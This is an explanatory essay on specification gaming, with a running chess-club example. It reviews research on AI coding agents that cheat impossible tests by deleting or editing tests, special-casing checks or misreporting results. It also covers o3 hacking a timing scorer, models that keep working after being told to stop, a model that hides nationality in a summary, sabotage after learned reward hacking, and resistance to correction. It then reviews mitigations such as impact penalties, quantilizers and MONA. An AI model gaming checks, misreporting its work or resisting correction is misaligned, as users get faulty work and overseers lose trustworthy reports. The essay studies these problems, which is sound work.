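Loosemore also suggests giving the AI code that checks its plans against the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them first. Both have a point, because they are describing different rules. Satisfaction is another proxy if the AI is told to maximise it, and the AI can raise it in unwanted ways. But if the AI must get permission before doing anything, rewiring people without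 permission breaks the rule.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Yudkowsky, illustrates the danger of treating a safeguard as a score. An imaginary device called the Outcome Pump makes some futures far more likely than others, and it gives a very low value to any future in which its user presses a "Regret Button". A burning beam kills the user, who had barely begun to reach for the button. Nobody pressed it, so the safeguard worked as written. But the device doesn't understand its user at all, so the story shows that a wish can leave things out, not that a system that understands people well would ignore those things.

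Bensinger's reply shows that a system could know what people meant and not care, but it doesn't show how likely that is. It also best fits an AI whose developers wrote its goal by hand as a formula. Language models have no such formula. They learn from human writing, and developers then train them to carry out requests as people mean them. When someone asks a model to shorten a letter, it doesn't usually delete everything after the greeting. In practice, these models often act on their understanding of what people want.

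Loosemore expected future AI to be more like this. He contrasted logic-based systems that have explicit goals with systems that balance many weak constraints at once, and noted that the world's roughly seven billion people were already systems of the second type. But people also game targets they understand. Staff at the Texas schools surely knew that the state wanted pupils to learn, and some schools still exempted the pupils likely to fail. But they did this through paperwork and didn't physically harm the pupils. A mind that balances many constraints can therefore exploit a target while still refusing the most extreme ways of meeting it.

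### Ninety tests out of ninety

Some of the training that language models receive rewards them for passing automatic tests. In coding, such a test runs part of a program and checks the result. Suppose a program passes 90 of its 100 tests, and an agent (a model that can take actions such as editing files) has to raise the pass rate. It can repair the program, or it can delete the ten tests that fail. If it deletes them, the program passes 90 of 90 tests, a rate of 100%, but still has all its faults.

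If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the pass rate is an average, and the formula for removing a chess player applies here too. Deleting one failing test raises the rate by 0.9/99, from 90% to about 90.9%. Repairing the fault behind that test raises it slightly more, to 91%, but might take hours, while deletion takes a second. Deleting the test harms users, who no longer receive a warning about a fault that is still there.

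This does happen. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer who complained that a coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests were failing. One complaint can't show how common the behaviour is, and an agent might delete a test by mistake or because the test is out of date. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed tasks that an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

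The researchers took 103 difficult problems, each requiring a single function, from one existing collection of programming tasks, and 349 repairs to real software with many files from another. They changed the tests for each task to contradict its written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. In the "one-off" version, they altered the expected result of a single test. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added another that contradicted it, so that no ordinary program could pass both.

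A language model wrote the changes. For the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that neither the original correct repair nor an unrepaired program could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests but had instructions not to modify them, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. They had up to ten attempts, with a report on the failed tests after each. An agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passed, and an ideal agent would score 0%.

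GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. With conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%. Its rate was much lower on the short problems, at 2.9% for the one-off version.

More capable models generally cheated more, which resembles the earlier finding that larger networks exploited flawed traffic objectives more thoroughly. But Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, even though both were newer and more capable.

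Claude models mostly cheated by changing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it. In one case, a test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 made a new kind of object that counted as equal to any text. This left the tests unchanged, so the agent had technically obeyed the instruction not to modify them.

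These rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work, because an honest agent always fails these tasks. Some passes may also come from misunderstanding rather than cheating. In real software, a strange test sometimes records an exception that the written description omits, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that in one case they could not tell whether the agent had misread the task or was making excuses. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation when an agent writes a function that classifies 7 as not prime.

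### Stricter instructions and permission to stop

If the models cheated because they didn't know what the user wanted, clearer instructions should have helped. Zhong and colleagues tested four wordings of the instructions on the short problems with conflicting tests. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that chose the tests was arguably obeying half of the instruction. The next loosest dropped the demand to pass, but GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under both wordings.

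The strictest wording told the model to stop if a test contradicted the description, explain the problem, and not shape its code to get past the test. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's to 33%. Strict wording made much less difference in the software repairs, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% under loose wording to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting agents end a repair task by asking for human help helped more. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. GPT-5 therefore seems to have cheated mostly because it had to continue until it passed or ran out of attempts. The original instructions had already told it to stop and explain, but the system kept returning its work with a list of failed tests. A chess coach who must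 report a higher average every week, and can't report that this is impossible, is under similar pressure.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them and restored ordinary performance, though other shortcuts remained. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

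### Ten times out of ten

Zhong and colleagues measured what agents did, while METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports what one agent said about its own conduct. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

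METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. It asked ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 had thought about the user's intention beforehand, and a question like this might prompt a "no". But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so it wasn't just admitting to whatever METR asked about. METR also worked with OpenAI to examine some of the reasoning o3 had written before acting. The examples they reviewed contained much the same reasoning about shortcuts as o3's visible answers.

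Instructions hardly helped here either. METR asked o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR described the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR warns that the story was contrived and that o3 could probably tell, so o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

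How often o3 cheated depended on the task. The rate was 0.7% across a broad set of software tasks, although METR may have missed some cases. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks where o3 could read the entire scoring program, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, even though the testers earned money for high scores. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

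These results suggest that a system can understand an intention and still not follow it. They don't quite match the story of the genie either, because the genie takes its instructions too literally, while o3 broke a plain instruction not to cheat. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for a high score in these tests. It had probably learned during training that such shortcuts earn reward, and then used them in a setting that looked similar. METR suggests that its coding tasks are more like the training in which models pursue high scores than the training in which they learn to follow users' wishes. If so, the same model could be considerate in conversation and cheat on a scored task.

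### "But I want to pass"

*Why Do Models Task Game* (2026), a later study, investigated the reasons for this behaviour, mainly in DeepSeek v4 Pro. It used a version of the prime-number task with six tests, one of which wrongly treated 7 as not prime. The model could read the program that calculated its score. An honest solution scored 5/6 under one rule and zero under another, which gave no credit if any test failed. The model cheated more often under the all-or-nothing rule, whether or not the instructions forbade cheating.

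The correct program and the user's wishes were the same under both rules, so a misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. Changing the amount of partial credit made no difference, and only whether there was any seemed to matter, so the model wasn't simply trying to get as many points as it could.

While reasoning about the task, the model sometimes decided to submit an honest solution and then wrote "But wait, I want to pass" or something similar. To test whether such sentences caused the cheating, the researchers restarted the reasoning just before five of them, about 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. On average, the sentence raised the cheating rate by only 5 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. A model's remarks about what it wants are therefore weak evidence of why it acts as it does.

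Another task closely resembled removing weak players. The model had to add an automatic check that would examine every file in a program for a certain kind of error and block any update that failed. It then had to make sure its own update passed. The program already contained 258 such errors. In 69 of 100 runs, DeepSeek v4 Pro left errors in place, typically by writing a check that covered only the files in the current update, so faulty files elsewhere in the program went unchecked.

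Some failures involved wishful thinking more than a choice to ignore the user. In one run, the model knew that the user wanted a chart to appear in under 150 milliseconds, but the computer was overloaded and the measured times ranged from 164 to 811. The model reasonably concluded that the measurements were unreliable. It then added a measured 129 milliseconds for part of the work to a guess of 20 for the rest, and announced that the total was under 150.

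Models can also keep pursuing a task after the user has stopped wanting the result. In another run of the chart task, the researchers inserted a notice that the work would be deleted that night and that nothing more was needed. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working toward the target, and Gemini did so even when told to end the session immediately. This did no harm here, but it is another example of the original target influencing models more than a clear statement of what the user wanted.

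Only software was at risk in these experiments. A model that narrows a check to avoid 258 errors might still refuse to expel a struggling club member, because its training probably contained far more guidance about treating people decently than about handling files that get in the way. The experiments show that understanding what was meant doesn't by itself prevent gaming, but they don't measure how strongly a model's other values would deter it from a plan that hurts someone.

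### Cheating that spreads

The models in Gallego's experiment may have learned to game tasks during training, and gaming learned on one kind of task can spread to others. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and others in which models trained on simple tasks that rewarded gaming went on to game more complicated ones, sometimes by changing the program that calculated their reward.

In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a wider effect in a model they trained on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, including attempts to sabotage code for safety research. Either preventing the cheating or using more varied safety training avoided this. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks also helped. It still learned to cheat,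 but it misbehaved much less in other ways, perhaps because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an accidental case. The designers meant to reward completed work, but in some training tasks where the model operated a computer, it could complete the work by guessing login details and was rewarded for doing so. The model then cheated in related ways on tasks outside the training. Anthropic reviewed all the training tasks of this kind and removed the faulty ones from later training.

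### Rates in 2026

By several measures, open cheating has become rarer in the newest models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model and falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from April 2026 for impossible coding problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports independent results from tasks with a tempting shortcut.

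| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no warning against cheating | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems, with a warning | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Average over tasks with a tempting shortcut | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |
| One such task, no mention of a test | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |
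| The same task, described as part of a benchmark | Fable 5.1: 53% | Fable 5.2: 7% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tasks differ between rows. The gap between GPT-5's 76% and Mythos Preview's 20%, for example, does not show that cheating fell by almost three-quarters.

On most of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs. In the remaining cases, which at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader, the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code in ways that mattered. It also exploited a weak scoring system on an ordinary programming task. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to shortcuts of a specific, recognisable kind.

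The last two rows of the table are also evidence on whether understanding what the user wants is enough to prevent cheating. They differ only by a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. That sentence gave no new information about what the user wanted, yet adding it cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The model could evidently recognise the shortcut as unwanted and avoid it, but did so much more reliably when told about the test. The result comes from a single task, and earlier models hardly reacted to such a sentence.

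Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during behavioural tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

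Progress hasn't been steady across companies either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when working as a coding agent. In an account of a 2026 METR report, Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an Anthropic agent that used a loophole even though its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds, much as o3 had done a year earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

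Anthropic has faced this problem itself. After its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common from one released model to the next, and suggested that better training tasks were the reason. But its checks before release had not shown that such severe misbehaviour was possible. Anthropic has since added a security exercise that has no permitted solution, like the tasks in ImpossibleBench.

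## Ways to repair the objective or limit the optimiser

Stricter instructions and better training have made coding agents cheat less often, but cheating still raises the score whenever nobody catches it. A designer can also change the score itself, or change how the optimiser searches for high scores. The chess club example shows which harms each of these repairs would and wouldn't prevent.

### Scoring everyone who ever joined

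The club's designer could replace the average rating of the players present with the average improvement of everyone who has ever joined. A player's improvement is their current rating minus their rating when they joined, and anyone the optimiser removes counts as zero. The table compares four plans for the usual ten players.

| Plan for one round | Change in average rating of those present | Average improvement of everyone who joined |
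|---|---|---|
| Coach all ten, who gain 20 points each | +20 | +20 |
| Expel the five weakest and coach nobody | +250 | 0 |
| Expel the weakest and coach the other nine, who gain 20 each | +70 | +18 |
| Expel the weakest and coach the other nine, who gain 25 each | +75 | +22.5 |

Expelling half the club, the best of these plans under the old objective, now scores zero. Shrinking the club before coaching also no longer raises the score, because the divisor stays at ten. Muir's count of eggs per hen housed used a fixed divisor in the same way.

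In the last row, the weakest player took up so much of the coach's time that the others learn faster without them. Expelling that player therefore raises even the new score, because the other nine together gain more than the expelled player loses. The self-driving cars that stayed on the ramp were a similar case.

Counting a removed player's rating change as zero creates another loophole. Suppose a player joined at 1400 and has since dropped to 1300. Expelling them replaces −100 with 0, which raises the average change across ten players by 10 points. The designer could keep counting the −100 after the player is removed, but the optimiser would still score higher by expelling anyone whose rating it predicts will fall further.

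The optimiser can also choose who joins. If the ten members gain 20 points a round and an eleventh would gain only 5, admitting the eleventh lowers the average to 18.6. Beginners usually improve fastest, so an optimiser using this score tends to admit them and exclude strong players who have little left to learn. The optimiser can also lower the entry ratings. A newcomer of true strength 1200 who takes the entry test after a sleepless night might start at 1000. When that player's rating recovers to 1200, the average improvement of the eleven players rises by 18 points without any lessons, almost as much as from a full round of coaching.

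### Forbidding removal

A ban on expelling members looks simpler, and it has the advantage of ruling out expulsion completely. Under the new score, a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the loss of a player.

But a ban on expelling members leaves the old objective in place, so the average still rises by 50 points when the weakest player leaves. The optimiser can drive that player away by pairing them only with the strongest members, raising the fees, or moving the beginners' session to six in the morning. It can also reject weak applicants without breaking the ban. Similarly, each time new state rules closed one way to leave out low scorers, the Texas schools found another.

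The two repairs work better together. The ban stops the optimiser from sacrificing one member for the rest, and the new score removes most of the reward for making people leave.

### Penalising changes that nobody can undo

Both repairs depend on someone having thought of removal first. Impact penalties are an attempt to do without that foresight by charging the optimiser for any large change to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

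r − βd

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure of d is relative reachability:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the present state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x and 0 if it can't, and one version also lowers it when x takes longer to reach. So d is the average loss of reachability. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, adds no penalty for further damage after the first irreversible act.

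Applying this to the club means counting possible membership lists and ignoring the ratings. Ten players can form 1,024 different lists, from the full club to an empty one. If members can leave at any time but an expelled player can never return, expelling one player puts the 512 lists that include them out of reach, so d is 0.5. Expelling a second player rules out half of the remaining lists, which adds 0.25, and the ninth expulsion adds only 0.002. Yet each expulsion of the weakest remaining player raises the average rating by 50 points.

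If β is 120, the first expulsion earns 50 points but incurs a penalty of 60, so a short-sighted optimiser expels no one. But one that looks ahead earns 450 points from nine expulsions, for a total penalty of about 120. Only a β above about 451 would deter it. A β that high would also deter some coaching, which has irreversible effects because players can't unlearn an opening. A round of coaching worth 20 points would lower the score if it made more than about 4% of all states unreachable.

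Krakovna and colleagues explain the choice of β with two examples. A robot crossing a room gains little time by walking through a vase, so a moderate penalty makes it go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The method therefore relies on harmful changes earning much less than intended ones. In the club, the harmful change earns more, with 50 points for an expulsion and 20 for a round of coaching.

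### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

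The table gives the results for relative reachability in the version that lowers R for long journeys.

| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sushi dish travels along a belt towards a customer | Taking the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A vase will fall off a belt, and the agent earns reward for saving it | Saving the vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
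| A box blocks the way to the goal | Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The club could go wrong in the same ways. If the baseline is the starting state, the optimiser would try to stop members from retiring or moving away, because their departure is an irreversible change. If the baseline is inaction, it might persuade a member not to quit, collect the reward, and then expel them, because they would have left if it had done nothing.

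The stepwise baseline avoids both problems but can miss delayed harm. Moving the beginners' evening changes nothing on the day, and by the time players drift away, their absence is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also simulate what would happen afterwards if the agent did nothing more. This requires a good model of the world and a sensible definition of doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

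These results show the penalties at their best because, for each test, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored highest on the designer's true preferences, which a real designer can't measure. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld.

### Random goals as a safeguard

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. They call this attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward for action a is

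R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅)

Here Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer should have written down, so protecting random goals tends to protect that one too.

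The full method achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline did so in three, and an agent with no penalty did so in two. Five random goals were enough in the one test that varied their number. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the stepwise baseline and the absolute value in the formula, and they expect that with those changes relative reachability would also pass all five.

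The absolute value penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch, because doing so preserves abilities that it would otherwise have lost. But the absolute value also penalises useful changes. The optimiser would be penalised for coaching chess players, because stronger players would let it win more team matches.

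The penalty also measures only changes in what the optimiser itself can do. If expelling a beginner changes none of the optimiser's options, the penalty is zero, even if the beginner strongly objects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which coloured cells live, die and spread. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The designers also wanted it to leave green cells alone, but the reward didn't depend on them. This version used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

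| Task | Damage to green cells, relative to an agent with no penalty | Reward, relative to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty therefore doesn't always reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning, and they were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. An agent with a simpler penalty on every changed cell did less damage than theirs in two of the tasks, but usually earned no reward when yellow cells kept appearing. The strength of Turner and colleagues' penalty, λ, also has to be chosen carefully, because their agent stopped moving when they raised it far enough.

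The last row is the most relevant to the club. The penalised agent removed red cells about as well as the unpenalised one, because removing them was its task. An optimiser scored on average rating earns points for removing weak players, so these players correspond to the red cells, not the green ones. SafeLife is good evidence that impact penalties reduce incidental damage, but it gives little reason to expect them to stop a harm that the objective rewards.

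### Penalties for language-model agents

The newest agents still commonly cause incidental damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and looked for changes the user had not authorised. These occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They were most frequent when requests were ambiguous, but still occurred in an average of 8.4% of runs on tasks with clear requests and a built-in trap.

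*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures with about five options at each step, and rated each option from 0 to 10. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the options, each for one concern such as harm or honesty. The penalty for an option was the sum of the differences between its five Haiku ratings and those of the option with the fewest ethical violations. The agent chose the option with the highest Sonnet rating after subtracting the penalty multiplied by a weight λ.

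The system adjusts λ as it runs. With a target violation rate of 10%, one avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation.

| Setting | Violation rate | Points in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

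A moderate target nearly halved the violations with no visible downside, but under the strictest target the agent lost most of what it gained by playing freely. These are averages over only ten runs per setting, and the points varied a good deal between runs.

This system, unlike the gridworld penalties, needs a way to detect violations after they happen. In the club, someone would have to notice each wrongful expulsion and report it. Overman and Bayati point out that the method controls a long-run rate and suits rare catastrophes less well. A 5% target is reasonable for white lies in a game, but a club that expelled a member on 5% of steps would soon have no members left.

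### Treating the objective as evidence

Another approach leaves the written objective alone and changes how the optimiser reads it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the objective as a clue to what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had certain situations in mind and chose an objective that works well in those. In symbols,

P(written objective | true goal) ∝ exp(βV)

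V is how well the agent would do, judged by the true goal, if it followed the written objective in the situations the designer considered, and β is the designer's skill at choosing objectives. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written objective which goals could have led the designer to choose it.

The club's designer had in mind clubs with a stable membership. In those clubs, "raise the average" and "raise the average and keep everyone" lead to the same coaching, so an optimiser can't tell from the written instruction which goal the designer meant. Suppose the second goal counts the loss of a member as −500. Expelling the weakest player is then worth 50 under the first goal and −450 under the second, while coaching is worth 20 under both. An optimiser that plans for the worst case will coach. One that maximises expected value will expel the player only if it gives the second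 goal a probability below 6%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot whose designer had considered only dirt, grass and the target. The training map contained no lava, but 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took its objective literally often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case mostly went around it, even when it had no lava sensor and its only clue was that the raw readings looked unfamiliar. It did less well when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some of the lava then looked like the target.

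The method fails if the objective was already wrong in the situations the designer considered. Suppose the designer tried the optimiser in a club where it could expel people, and didn't notice that it expelled some. The optimiser would then treat those expulsions as evidence that the designer wanted them. The list of possible goals must also include something close to the true one. If "keep everyone" were not on the list, the optimiser could not infer it. The tests covered only goals that are weighted sums of measured features.

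Language models meet this last requirement much more easily. Unlike the robot, however, they may draw the right inference and still pursue the score, as the coding agents did.

### Choosing among good ordinary plans

A designer could also keep the flawed objective and have the optimiser search less hard. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, suggests that programmers who use evolutionary algorithms could borrow methods that settle for a good enough result. This alone doesn't protect the weak players, because if any plan that raises the average by 20 points is good enough, the optimiser can still choose to expel someone.

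The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses plans partly at random. It starts from a list of ordinary plans, each with the probability that an ordinary decision-maker would choose it. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies that a plan's chance of being drawn is at most its ordinary probability divided by q.

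Suppose 1 ordinary plan in 1,000 removes players, and that plan ranks highest. An optimiser that takes the best plan will certainly choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it with probability at most 0.001/0.1, or 1 in 100. With q = 0.01 the limit is 1 in 10, and with q = 0.001 the quantilizer is no safer than the ordinary optimiser. Even at 1 in 100 per round, the chance of at least one removal over 100 rounds is about 63%.

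*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random apple is very probably fine, even if nobody has inspected the heap. But the paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. If the designer learns about ordinary plans from clubs that expel members in 5% of cases, the limit on the chance of expulsion at q = 0.1 is 1 in 2. The right value of q is also uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents of this kind, leaves open how an agent might set its own threshold as it learns.

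Developers already use something close to a quantilizer with language models. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one. A type of answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts can be picked only if it is among the N, so with N = 10 its chance is again at most about 1 in 100. A larger N gives better answers but weakens this protection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that the scoring program may be accurate only on typical answers, so picking the highest score can lead to reward hacking. It proposes subtracting points from answers whose scores are uncertain.

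### Rewarding one step at a time

Some harmful plans work only because an early step sets up a later reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from all the rewards that follow an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train it to choose the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

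In the beginners' evening example, the optimiser moves the session to six in the morning, and the average doesn't change that week. A month later, the three weakest players have stopped coming and the average is up by 150 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the optimiser for that rise. Under MONA, its reward for the new timetable depends only on the overseer's judgement of the change. An overseer who sees no benefit in a six o'clock start won't approve it, even without suspecting that it is a way to drive out weak players.

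Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, using two tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The researchers had told the model to begin as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the experiment less natural.

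In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA-trained model did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality.

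A third test, in a gridworld, varied the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it was trained to optimise. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. Those with a short horizon did the task properly, although the horizon had to be somewhat longer when the overseer's judgements were unreliable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training, and began testing overseers that learn what to approve of.

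The overseer must judge plans without seeing how they turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result a frozen copy of the model went on to achieve, the loan model learned to hide nationality again. Selecting among finished agents might also undo the protection, much as population-based training revealed a hidden incentive in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

MONA doesn't address harm that increases the reward in a single step. Expelling the weakest player raises the average by 50 points, 30 more than a round of coaching. To prevent this, the overseer has to recognise the expulsion as bad and deduct more than 30 points from the reward for it. If the overseer's judgement is too lenient, or is based on the same ratings, the agent will learn to expel people.

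### What caution costs

Scoring everyone who joined does not penalise an honest coach, but the designer has to know in advance that removal is the danger. The more general repairs need less foresight, but they tend to rule out good unusual plans along with harmful ones.

Suppose the ordinary coaching plans produce gains spread evenly between 0 and 20 points a round. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top tenth, which averages about 19, so the club gains only about a point less than it would from the best ordinary plan. But if one plan in a million contains a brilliant new way of teaching chess, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it, because the rule that makes expulsions unlikely also makes other rare plans unlikely.

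Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava, and they expect that asking the designer questions will overcome this. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 from the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it.

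In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. They meant it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, and for special cases where even a low rate of hidden failure would be unacceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with AI that could match people across most tasks, also favours short planning horizons over weaker optimisation. Weaker optimisation makes an agent worse at everything it does, whereas a short horizon leaves its performance on short tasks intact. In the paper's view, the safety gained from weaker optimisation probably wouldn't justify the lost performance.

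### A limit on optimisation in general

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation whatever the cost. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops before reaching the optimum.
2. The objective never fully captures what its designers want.
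3. Mathematical work on Goodhart's law shows that some gaps between a measure and a goal are harmless, while others make further optimisation disastrous. Nobody knows which kind these are.
4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A capable agent that passes it would have reason to resist correction, so the mistake might be permanent.

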